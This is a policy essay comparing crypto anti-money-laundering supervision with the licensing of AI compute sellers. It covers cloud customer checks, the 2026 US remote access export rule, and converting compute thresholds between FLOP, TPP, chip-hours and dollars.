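The hard part of a crypto investigation is connecting an address with a person, which analysts do with varying accuracy. A cloud company knows from the start who signed the contract, unless the customer gave a false identity. Its bills show how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, and the customer's competitors never see these bills.

The hard part of tracing compute is finding all of a customer's purchases. Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages, each at a different cloud company. Each company has an accurate bill for its quarter of the work but doesn't know about the rest. If these had been four bitcoin payments from one address, anyone with an internet connection could have added them up. To add up the compute, a regulator would have to obtain confidential records from all four companies. It would also have to recognize that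 the records concerned the same customer, which is difficult if a different subsidiary signed each contract.

Crypto investigators can do much of their work with analysis software, without asking anyone for records, whereas compute investigators would need legal powers at every step, including powers to get records from other countries. Cross-border cooperation is limited even in crypto, where investigators in every country can read the same ledger.

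Outsiders can also use a public ledger to check what an exchange tells its regulator, because a large transfer that the exchange leaves out is still on the blockchain. A cloud company produces its own billing records, and if it left out a customer, outsiders would have no public record to check them against.

The closest thing to a public record of compute is estimates like Epoch AI's, which are based on financial filings, analysts' figures and electricity use. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in terms of electrical power. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives a range of roughly 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The width of that range is about 150 times the 10,000 chips in the illustrative run, so such estimates can show which developers are largest but would not reveal individual purchases.

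Cloud bills also have limits. Heim and colleagues think that billing information and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish training a model from running a finished one, and measure how much compute each used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on. An exchange is in a somewhat similar position, since it can see that Ana sent €5,000 to an address but not what she bought with it.

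### Does concentration make compute easier to regulate?

The cloud market would be easier to supervise than crypto has been in any large market. A regulator would have three giant companies and several dozen smaller ones to supervise, few enough to get to know them all. It could keep inspectors permanently at the largest, as bank supervisors do. The biggest customers already negotiate long contracts, so providers would mostly be adding questions to those negotiations.

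But concentration alone did little to help regulators control crypto. Binance operated without naming a headquarters for much of its time as the largest exchange, and pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering law only in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have behaved like that, because they are listed American companies with billions of dollars' worth of buildings in known places. The fixed location of data centres probably helps regulators more than their concentrated ownership does.

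The large cloud companies also have their own interests in AI. Google rents compute to Anthropic, has invested in it, and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and develops its own models, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. SpaceX now rents some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its own AI business.

AML rules are based on the assumption that an exchange has no stake in its customers beyond the fees they pay. A cloud company might apply the rules leniently to a developer it partly owns. It might also use them as an excuse to delay a rival, or learn from a customer check when that rival plans its next big training run. The collapse of FTX illustrates the first danger. The exchange's software exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder, from limits that applied to other customers, and much of the customer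 money that FTX misused went to Alameda.

Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's competition authority were already looking into the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expected customer checks to have little effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to the largest providers and to workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. This reasonably answers worries about the burden on small firms, but it doesn't address conflicts of interest, which are worst among the largest providers. In findings published in January 2025, the commission's staff raised a concern that these partnerships give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information. A government could reduce the problem by having providers send facts to a regulator and letting officials judge them. Providers could also keep their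 compliance staff apart from their AI laboratories, much as banks separate their advisers from their traders.

Specialist clouds, often called neoclouds, mostly don't own a frontier laboratory, but they can depend heavily on one or two customers. An exchange loses a few euros in fees if it turns Ana away, while Lambda would lose a $35 billion commitment if it had to turn Anthropic away. Gibson, citing the research firm GlobalData, writes that neoclouds spend far more cash than they generate and borrow heavily to build data centres that earn nothing until they open. This gives them a strong reason not to check too closely on a customer who can pay.

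Regulators would find it hard to use their strongest penalty, closure, against the largest cloud providers. ESMA could tell unlicensed crypto firms to close their European business by July 2026 because few people outside crypto would be affected. Closing Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud business would disrupt the hospitals, banks and government departments that run on it. In December 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. A government is very unlikely to close a company that its own military relies on, but it could limit a penalty to the company's AI chip rentals.

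Checks on sellers would also miss developers that use their own chips or a parent company's, as Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI mostly do. By Epoch AI's central estimates, these three used 52% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, used the other 48%. A rule that covered only rented compute could therefore miss about half of what the leading developers use, though the estimates are rough and include compute for running models as well as training them.

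That share could grow. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Leasing a whole data centre raises a related problem. If the developer pays a fixed rent for the building and everything in it, the owner may have no commercial reason to measure how much computing the chips do.

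The rental market, meanwhile, has become more varied. The three largest clouds' combined share of spending rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026 it was back at about 61%. This is compatible with the growing concentration of chip ownership, because the big companies keep many of their chips for their own use and the two sets of figures cover different periods.

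Newer sellers are also spread over more countries. The research firm Gartner put 17 companies on its 2026 list of AI cloud providers (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*). The list includes the American giants as well as Nebius of the Netherlands, OVHcloud of France, Nscale of Britain and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. An American licence requirement would not automatically apply to all of them.

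Any of these companies, even a small one, could host the illustrative run if it had 10,000 suitable chips to spare. GlobalData expects many of the weaker neoclouds to merge or sell themselves to competitors, especially if the planned stock-market listings of Lambda and Nscale go badly. That would leave regulators with fewer companies to supervise. In the meantime, the sellers that can least afford compliance staff may be the ones that most need new customers.

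## Deciding which sellers of compute need a licence

Crypto regulators have used three tests to decide which firms need a licence: where a firm is based, where its customers are, and what it does. Under an activity test, a firm needs a licence if it swaps tokens or holds them for customers, whatever it calls itself. Most laws combine an activity test with a location test, and firms look for gaps between the two, as they did in Singapore.

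For compute, regulators could also use the location of the chips, since a training run takes place in particular buildings that officials can inspect.

Suppose a developer in India wants to rent 10,000 chips for a month. It signs a contract with a reseller in Singapore, which gets its capacity from a Dutch cloud company. The Dutch company bought its chips from Nvidia, an American company, and keeps them in Norway, in a building owned by a local property firm. Five governments have some reason to regulate this deal, and each could pick a different company to license.

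### Who could hold the licence

| Licence holder | What it knows | What the licence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The first buyer | Later resale and rental; chips that companies design for their own use |
| Data-centre owner | The tenant and its electricity use | The tenant's customers |
| Cloud operator | Who signed the contract, and how many chips they used for how long | Developers behind a reseller; the customer's purchases from other clouds |
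| Reseller | The developer, unless another reseller stands in between | Developers that buy directly from an operator |
| Developer with its own cluster | Its own use | All rented compute |

Few companies sell AI chips, and governments already regulate them through export controls. A company such as Google, which designs many of its own chips, still needs a factory to make them, so a government can put some obligations on the factory instead. But neither a seller such as Nvidia nor a chip factory can know who will rent the chips two years after they are sold.

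Regulators could easily find the Norwegian property firm, and it would struggle to relocate. But it may supply only the building, power and cooling, without operating the computers. A licence could require it to name its tenants, and regulators could use the names to look for unlicensed cloud operators.

The Dutch cloud operator is the best single choice for a licence, because it can both measure the work and stop it. However, licensing only the operator would leave resellers uncovered. A reseller needs no hardware, so anyone can set one up quickly and move it as easily as a small crypto exchange. A government could hold operators responsible for the resellers they supply instead of licensing every reseller. Resellers would probably resist giving the operator their customers' names, since the operator could then offer those customers a lower price directly.

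Norway could achieve a good deal by licensing everyone who operates large clusters on its territory, wherever they are incorporated, and requiring reports from operators who keep the chips for their own use. An Indian developer could still buy computing power in a country without such a law.

The definition of an operator also needs care. American proposals mostly refer to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which the customer rents basic computing resources and runs its own software on them. A company that trains models to order might argue that it falls outside this definition because it sells a finished product. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief on a bill before Congress, criticises the Senate version of the bill for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

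### Registers, licences and permits

Registering sellers is the lightest option. A company files a form, as exchanges do with FinCEN, and the government gets a list of sellers. Under a licensing system, officials vet each company before it opens and can later revoke its licence. In either case, the government learns about buyers only if the law also requires sellers to check and report them.

Under export controls, officials license individual transactions rather than sellers. In January 2026, for example, BIS (2026) began to review applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. An official who handles such an application can see who the buyer is before the seller ships anything. Crypto regulators have never had this advantage, because no official approves bitcoin purchases in advance. Licensing each transaction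 is practical for the largest compute deals, which are few and take months to negotiate. But it would be too slow for a start-up that needs chips next week, and the government learns nothing about deals that need no permit.

A licence for the developer would apply wherever it trained its models, including on its own chips. But officials would have to decide who is fit to train a large model, which is much harder than judging whether a cloud company keeps proper records.

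### American attempts since 2021

The United States has tried several of these approaches.

| Measure | Who would have duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on foreign cloud users, January 2021 | US cloud companies | Apparently still in force, but needs a Commerce Department rule to take effect |
| AI executive order, October 2023 | US cloud companies and AI developers, among others | Revoked in January 2025 |
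| Proposed rule on customer identification, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Apparently never finished |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters and foreign buyers of chips | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Whoever BIS chose to regulate | Passed the House in January 2026; still in a Senate committee in August |
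| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Nobody, since reports would be voluntary | Introduced in the House |
| 2026 remote access rule | Chip exporters, and owners and operators of data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 |

President Trump signed the 2021 order the day before his first term ended. The Commerce Department asked for public comments that September but didn't publish a proposal until January 2024. By then President Biden had signed the AI order, so the proposal, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered both customer identification and reports on AI training.

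The draft borrowed heavily from banking rules. Each cloud company would have needed a written programme for identifying its customers. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, lists the minimum information as names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Companies would also have had to identify foreign beneficial owners, including anyone with at least 25% of a customer. The programme had to set out what the company would do if it couldn't verify a customer, such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it. The duties extended to the foreign resellers of American cloud companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*.

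The aim was to identify foreign customers, but a company can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The identification duty also had no minimum purchase, so it would have covered a foreign student renting one small server for a hobby website. An exchange treats Ana in much the same way, whereas Egan and Heim proposed a high threshold.

Web hosts and other internet companies objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for such firms, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" and expected it to harm many companies, internet users' privacy and even national security. Commerce appears never to have finished the rule. The part of the draft about AI training lost its basis when the AI order was revoked, but the part about identifying customers rested on President Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle still complete it.

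The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, regulated chip sales instead. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. To use one of its exemptions, some buyers would have had to certify that they would not pass the chips on outside a list of trusted countries. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the promise also covered access through cloud services. This would have made these buyers responsible for controlling who later rented the chips. Another law firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, wrote in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* that most of the rule's requirements would start on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

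Many in Congress thought BIS lacked the legal power to regulate compute rental. The House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is meant to grant that power. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would let BIS regulate such access but would not itself require anyone to get a licence.

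The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. In the House debate, Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained that President Trump had rescinded the Diffusion Rule without replacing it (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate has been slower. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill. A July report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed three other chip bills as expected in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but not this one.

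Crypto exchanges must report suspicious customers, but an American cloud company that does the same may be breaking the law. The news agency IANS reports in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that existing law stops cloud companies from giving customers' content or records to the government, and that a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let them report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, described the bill as requiring companies to verify their users' identities, but the reporting that IANS describes is voluntary. An American licence that required sellers to report customers would need a change to the same law or a way around it.

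### How the 2026 remote access rule works

For most of this period, renting chips to someone did not count as exporting them. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Norway that had lawfully bought Nvidia chips could therefore rent them to a Chinese developer that Nvidia was not allowed to supply.

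BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, closes much of this gap by requiring a licence for the chips, without declaring rental to be an export. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they are for a data centre that will supply a lot of compute to certain customers.

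Suppose the Dutch cloud company wants more chips for its Norwegian site, where it plans to serve the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. Nvidia, as the exporter, has to answer several questions.

**Does the seller know about the customer?** US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided finding out. The rule also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners from the listed countries.

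**How much compute will the customer get?** The requirement applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the compute can be at one data centre or across several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. The Dutch company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by spreading the customer's compute over three linked sites. Compute from unrelated providers doesn't appear to be added together.

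The rule applies if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. It therefore covers the subsidiary despite its Singapore address, because its ultimate parent is in China.

**What will the customer do with the chips?** Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, needs no licence under section 744.24. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) adds that the customer must use the compute only for this purpose and that the required reports must be filed. The Dutch company may find it hard to confirm exclusive use from its billing records.

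If the answers show that the rule covers the sale, Nvidia applies for a licence and BIS decides case by case. A licence can also be needed after delivery. If the Norwegian site opens with only European customers and takes on the Chinese developer a year later, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence at that point. Building the chips into a server made elsewhere doesn't avoid the rule, because it has no exception for foreign goods with a small amount of American content.

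BIS sees a high risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will divert chips elsewhere. Advanced chips going to these countries now need a licence no matter who will rent them, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. If the Dutch company had chosen Malaysia instead of Norway, it would have needed a licence to serve even its European customers.

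Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to the listed customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Existing crypto firms in the EU had far longer. The data centres must hold the licence by the deadline, so they depend on BIS deciding in time. Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS only four weeks to change the rule before the deadline.

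### Data centres inside the United States

The rule probably doesn't apply if the same Chinese developer rents chips in Virginia. It requires a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The rule's summary refers to overseas data centres, and BIS described the rule's purpose in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as stopping evasion through data centres in third countries. However, one passage of the rule refers to data centres "wherever located", which seems to include American ones.

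American providers do face some limits. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to 2025 BIS guidance that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement depends on what the customer is likely to do with the model, and would be hard to apply to an ordinary commercial chatbot.

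The US government now has clearer rules for an American chip in Norway than for one in Virginia. One practical reason to start abroad is that American officials can much more easily inspect a site in Virginia or demand its records. But they still need to know which site to look at, and no general rule requires American cloud companies to tell them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS fill this gap, because its definition covers a foreign user of a controlled chip wherever the chip is.

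### A chip licence, not a register of buyers

The 2026 rule licenses transactions rather than cloud companies, and it will not give the US government a list of everyone who rents large amounts of compute. The Indian developer in the earlier example, or an American or French one, could rent all 10,000 chips in Norway without appearing in any application under section 744.24. The rule also doesn't cover a developer that builds its own cluster in Texas.

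BIS should still learn from licence applications which data centres serve Chinese customers, and reports under the exemptions will cover recommender systems and American companies' chips in the five high-risk countries. This information will help the government enforce export controls, but it won't be enough to identify who is training frontier models.

BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS issued it and will run it. FinCEN, which supervises crypto exchanges, is part of the Treasury, but the rule resembles the Treasury's sanctions more than its AML rules. Sanctions require a seller to find out whether a customer belongs to a forbidden group, whereas AML rules require it to identify all its customers and report odd behaviour by any of them. A sanctions-type rule is less of a burden for most customers, who have nothing to prove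 once the seller knows where their ultimate parent is. It is weak against a customer that hides its parent, because the seller then sees an ordinary foreign company and has no general duty to report it.

### Objections and the dispute over past deals

BIS issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first, so companies can comment only now that it is in force. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the Commerce Department relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and was able to skip much of the usual process by calling the rule "interim final".

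Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), written about the bill ten months before the rule, warned that treating rental like an export could seriously disrupt cloud companies, which had built their compliance systems for nearly twenty years on the assumption that it was not one. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comment. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider using separate compute for customers from the listed countries. If many do so, regulators may find Chinese use easier to see, but operators will lose some of the efficiency of running all their chips as one pool.

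BIS's authority is also in some doubt. In June 2026 FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the Remote Access Security Act, wrote that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model by remote access to American chips. Five months later BIS imposed a similar requirement. It attached the requirement to the chips, which was probably the safer legal route because its power over exports is well established. The hardest case to defend may be a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and later accepts a Chinese customer, because no chip moves and BIS has to treat the new use as a transfer. A legal challenge to the requirement would be less likely to succeed if Congress clearly gave BIS the power to impose it.

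A separate argument concerns deals made before November 2026. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Cloud companies can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, but BIS has newer material to support its position. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the recipient is in another country. BIS also published its warning about access for AI training in 2025.

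The older opinions fit an ordinary cloud company that buys chips for many customers, one of which is Chinese. They fit less well if a company in Malaysia bought chips for a single Chinese developer and gave it sole use of them for their whole working life, because an official could reasonably call the developer the real recipient. A great deal of money may depend on where courts draw the line, since a company that broke the old rules could face penalties for past sales, while one that complied only needs to get a licence now.

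In a similar dispute over crypto, American securities regulators sued exchanges for selling unregistered securities, and the exchanges replied that nobody had told them which tokens counted as securities. The regulators dropped several of the biggest cases in 2025, after a change of government, and the courts never fully settled the question. A compute law that defined rental from the start would avoid this kind of dispute.

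### Rules in other countries

Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. EconoTimes reports that Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether the company Speedmatrix had lawfully re-exported chips it had imported. The permit requirement applies when chips cross the border and doesn't cover renting them out inside Malaysia. Singapore, one of the five high-risk countries on the American list, was still reviewing the rule in November and talking to affected companies and the US government.

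The EU already has something like a register of sellers, created for cybersecurity. Under the 2022 NIS2 directive, cloud and data-centre companies above a certain size must give the authorities their address, contact details and a list of the countries they serve. A foreign cloud company that offers services in the EU must appoint a representative there. These rules don't cover the companies' customers. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on developers, who must notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

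China requires companies that rent out data-centre or cloud capacity there to hold a telecommunications licence, under rules that predate today's large AI models. A government that already keeps a register or issues licences could add questions about AI chips and their largest users without creating a new office, though these systems were not built to find large training runs.

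## Setting the size of purchase that triggers a check

Licensed sellers of compute would need to know which customers to check. Proposals range from the draft American rule of January 2024, which had no minimum purchase, to Egan and Heim's very high threshold. Crypto regulators also use thresholds, though far smaller ones, and customers have had years to find ways around them.

### Crypto thresholds and structuring

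An exchange must identify customers when they open an account, however little they plan to spend. The Financial Action Task Force's (FATF's) thresholds matter mainly for people without an account and for the Travel Rule, which requires exchanges to pass on details of the sender and recipient with each transfer. Someone making a one-off bitcoin purchase at a cash machine needs an identity check if it exceeds 1,000 dollars or euros. Countries may use the same figure for the Travel Rule. Below that amount, exchanges still collect the names and wallet addresses of the sender and recipient, but they don't have to verify them unless something looks suspicious.

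The United States applies the Travel Rule to transfers of $3,000 or more, a figure it took from an older rule for bank transfers. The EU has no minimum for transfers between two crypto service providers, so if Ana sends €5 from one European exchange to another, her details go with it. The European Parliament pushed for this because anyone can easily split a crypto transfer to stay below a threshold. But when Ana moves more than €1,000 in tokens to or from a self-hosted wallet, her exchange must also check whether the wallet is hers.

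American banks had the same problem with cash. Their $10,000 reporting rule dates from the early 1970s, but regulators hardly enforced it until 1985, when the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty. According to Egan and Heim, reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion. Congress made structuring a crime the following year. (Egan and Heim date the offence to 2001, but the law of that year only widened it.)

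Banks must also add up one person's cash transactions across all branches over a day if they know the transactions are related. FATF's threshold for one-off crypto customers likewise applies to the combined value of transactions that appear to be linked.

This adding up works only within one company. If a customer pays $9,000 into each of three banks, no bank has to file the $10,000 report, and the government relies on an employee noticing that one of the payments is odd. The criminal offence also covers splitting money between banks, but prosecutors must prove that the customer meant to avoid the report. A similar offence for compute would need to require the same proof of intent, because AI developers often rent from several cloud providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

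### What a seller can measure

Suppose the Indian developer from the earlier example orders 10,000 H100 chips from the Dutch cloud company for 30 days. The company could measure the size of this order in four ways.

| Measure | Size of this order | Does the seller know it at signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | At most 2.6 × 10^25; about 10^25 in practice | Only the maximum |
| Chip speed available at once | 158 million TPP | Yes |
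| Chip-hours | 7.2 million | Yes, if the customer reserves the chips in advance |
| Money | $21.6 million at $3 an hour | Yes, if the price is fixed |

AI laws measure total FLOP, but that depends on what the customer does after signing. The seller can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the contract, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. Real training runs at a fraction of top speed, often around 40%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The customer might also split the contract period among ten small runs, or use it to run a finished model. The seller's figure is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single run.

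A threshold based on chip speed is easier to apply, because the seller can work out the speed from the order. But it doesn't include how long the customer has the chips, so someone who rents 10,000 chips for an afternoon has the same total processing performance (TPP) as someone who keeps them for a year.

Chip-hours already appear on customers' bills. If a customer pays as it goes, the total builds up gradually, so Egan and Heim want providers to monitor usage continuously and start the check before the customer reaches the threshold. An hour on a newer chip does more work, with Nvidia's B200 performing more than twice as many 16-bit operations in an hour as an H100. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their own compute in chip-hours, which requires a separate method for combining different kinds of chip.

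Crypto rules set the threshold in money, which works less well for computing power. Big customers negotiate discounts, and a cloud company can offer a low price to a developer it partly owns. Chips also do more work per dollar every few years, so a fixed sum would let larger and larger runs through without a check.

### Thresholds already in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will.

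California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same compute figure. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

President Biden's AI order used 10^26 too, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also required owners to report clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at top speed. All of these thresholds lapsed with the order.

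The EU and state thresholds put duties on developers, so a cloud company doesn't have to do anything when a customer passes one. The 12 million TPP threshold in the 2026 remote access rule applies to chip exporters, who have to estimate the TPP before they ship the chips.

### From 12 million TPP to 10^26 FLOP

These thresholds use different units and are far apart once converted. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is about 15,800 TPP (989 × 16). A threshold of 12 million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

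If 760 H100s run at 40% of their top speed, they perform 760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, operations a second. At that rate:

- 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 385 days
- 10^26 FLOP takes about ten and a half years

A customer just below the limit in the American export rule would therefore need more than a year to reach the EU threshold, and could not realistically reach California's. The limit is this low partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to cover computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, and a few hundred chips can run a large model for many people.

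The cost of a run depends on its total chip-hours, not the number of chips. An H100 at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of top speed. That would be 130 million chip-hours, which looks too high. An H100's top speed is 989 trillion operations a second, so about 38,000 chips would be enough at the same 34% over the same 90 days.

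H100 rental prices have mostly been between $2 and $4 an hour in recent years, so the 10^26 run would cost $140 million to $280 million. The table uses $3 an hour.

| Threshold | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| FATF Travel Rule minimum | 330 | $1,000 |
| US Travel Rule minimum | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP (biological models, revoked) | 70,000 | $210,000 |
| 12 million TPP (2026 remote access rule) | 550,000 a month | $1.7 million a month |
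| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 7 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 70 million | $210 million |

California's threshold is about 70,000 times the US Travel Rule minimum. A compute rule with a $1,000 threshold, which FATF allows for its own rule, would cover anyone who rented a single H100 for two weeks.

Large purchases of computing power are harder to split than crypto transfers, so compute regulators can use a threshold where the EU decided that crypto regulators could not. Someone moving $1 million in bitcoin can split it into a thousand transfers with a short script and some fees. Splitting a training run means negotiating several large contracts, moving terabytes of data and setting up a new cluster each time. But the threshold will only work if related purchases are added together.

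### One training run at four clouds

Suppose a law requires a check on any customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in a year, and leaves each provider to do its own counting. The developer mentioned earlier, which splits its training into four stages at four cloud companies, plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It rents 10,000 H100s from each company in turn, and each stage takes about 15 days and costs around $10.5 million. Between stages, the developer copies the partly trained model to the next company.

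| What the rule counts | Amount | Is there a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Everything one customer group buys from one provider | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| One provider's linked data centres | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Everything one customer group buys from all providers | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, about halfway through the run |
| Chip speed at one provider, with a limit of 12 million TPP | 158 million TPP | Yes, at all four, before any training |

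Adding up purchases by customer group is still worthwhile, because it stops the developer from avoiding the check by splitting a purchase among four subsidiaries at the same cloud company. American banks do the same with cash deposited at different branches. Like the banks, the cloud company has to realise that the customers belong together.

The 2026 rule's test for linked data centres stops a provider from keeping a customer under the limit by giving it, say, 5 million TPP at each of three linked sites. But the four clouds in the example would probably not count as linked, because they have separate owners and the developer only copies a file from one to the next.

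Counting across all providers would find the run, if somebody could match up the records, but only after half the training.

The speed test works better because a developer that wants to train quickly needs many chips at once, whichever company it rents them from. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both the total operations and the rate. If the developer used one cluster at a time and stayed under 12 million TPP at every cloud, the same run would take more than two years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. The developer could instead try to train on small clusters at many companies simultaneously, but that is technically harder.

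A speed test has the opposite weakness, because it would cover film studios, weather forecasters and companies that only run finished models, if they rent enough advanced chips. A government could ask these customers for very little, perhaps a name, an ultimate parent company and a sentence about the purpose, and reserve the full check for those whose yearly total also passes 10^25 FLOP. FATF similarly lets exchanges collect names without verifying them for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros.

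### The case against measuring compute

A compute threshold rests on the idea that a model trained with more compute is more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer operations. Suppose these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. By then, an equally dangerous model would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

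Inflation has made the $10,000 bank threshold stricter without any decision by lawmakers. The threshold hasn't changed since the 1970s, when it was worth more than $75,000 in today's money, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small. Better algorithms also change the effect of a compute rule without any decision by lawmakers, but they make it weaker.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability and says that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. The operation counts include the reinforcement learning that follows the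 first stage of training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish cited an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face that fell outside the rules because of the threshold. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

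Developers can also increase capability in ways that a count of training compute misses. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which can give it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A finished model can do better when it uses more compute on each answer, and none of that compute counts as training.

An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs half as many chip-hours in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Total processing performance (TPP) adjusts for this by multiplying speed by bit length, but a plain FLOP threshold doesn't.

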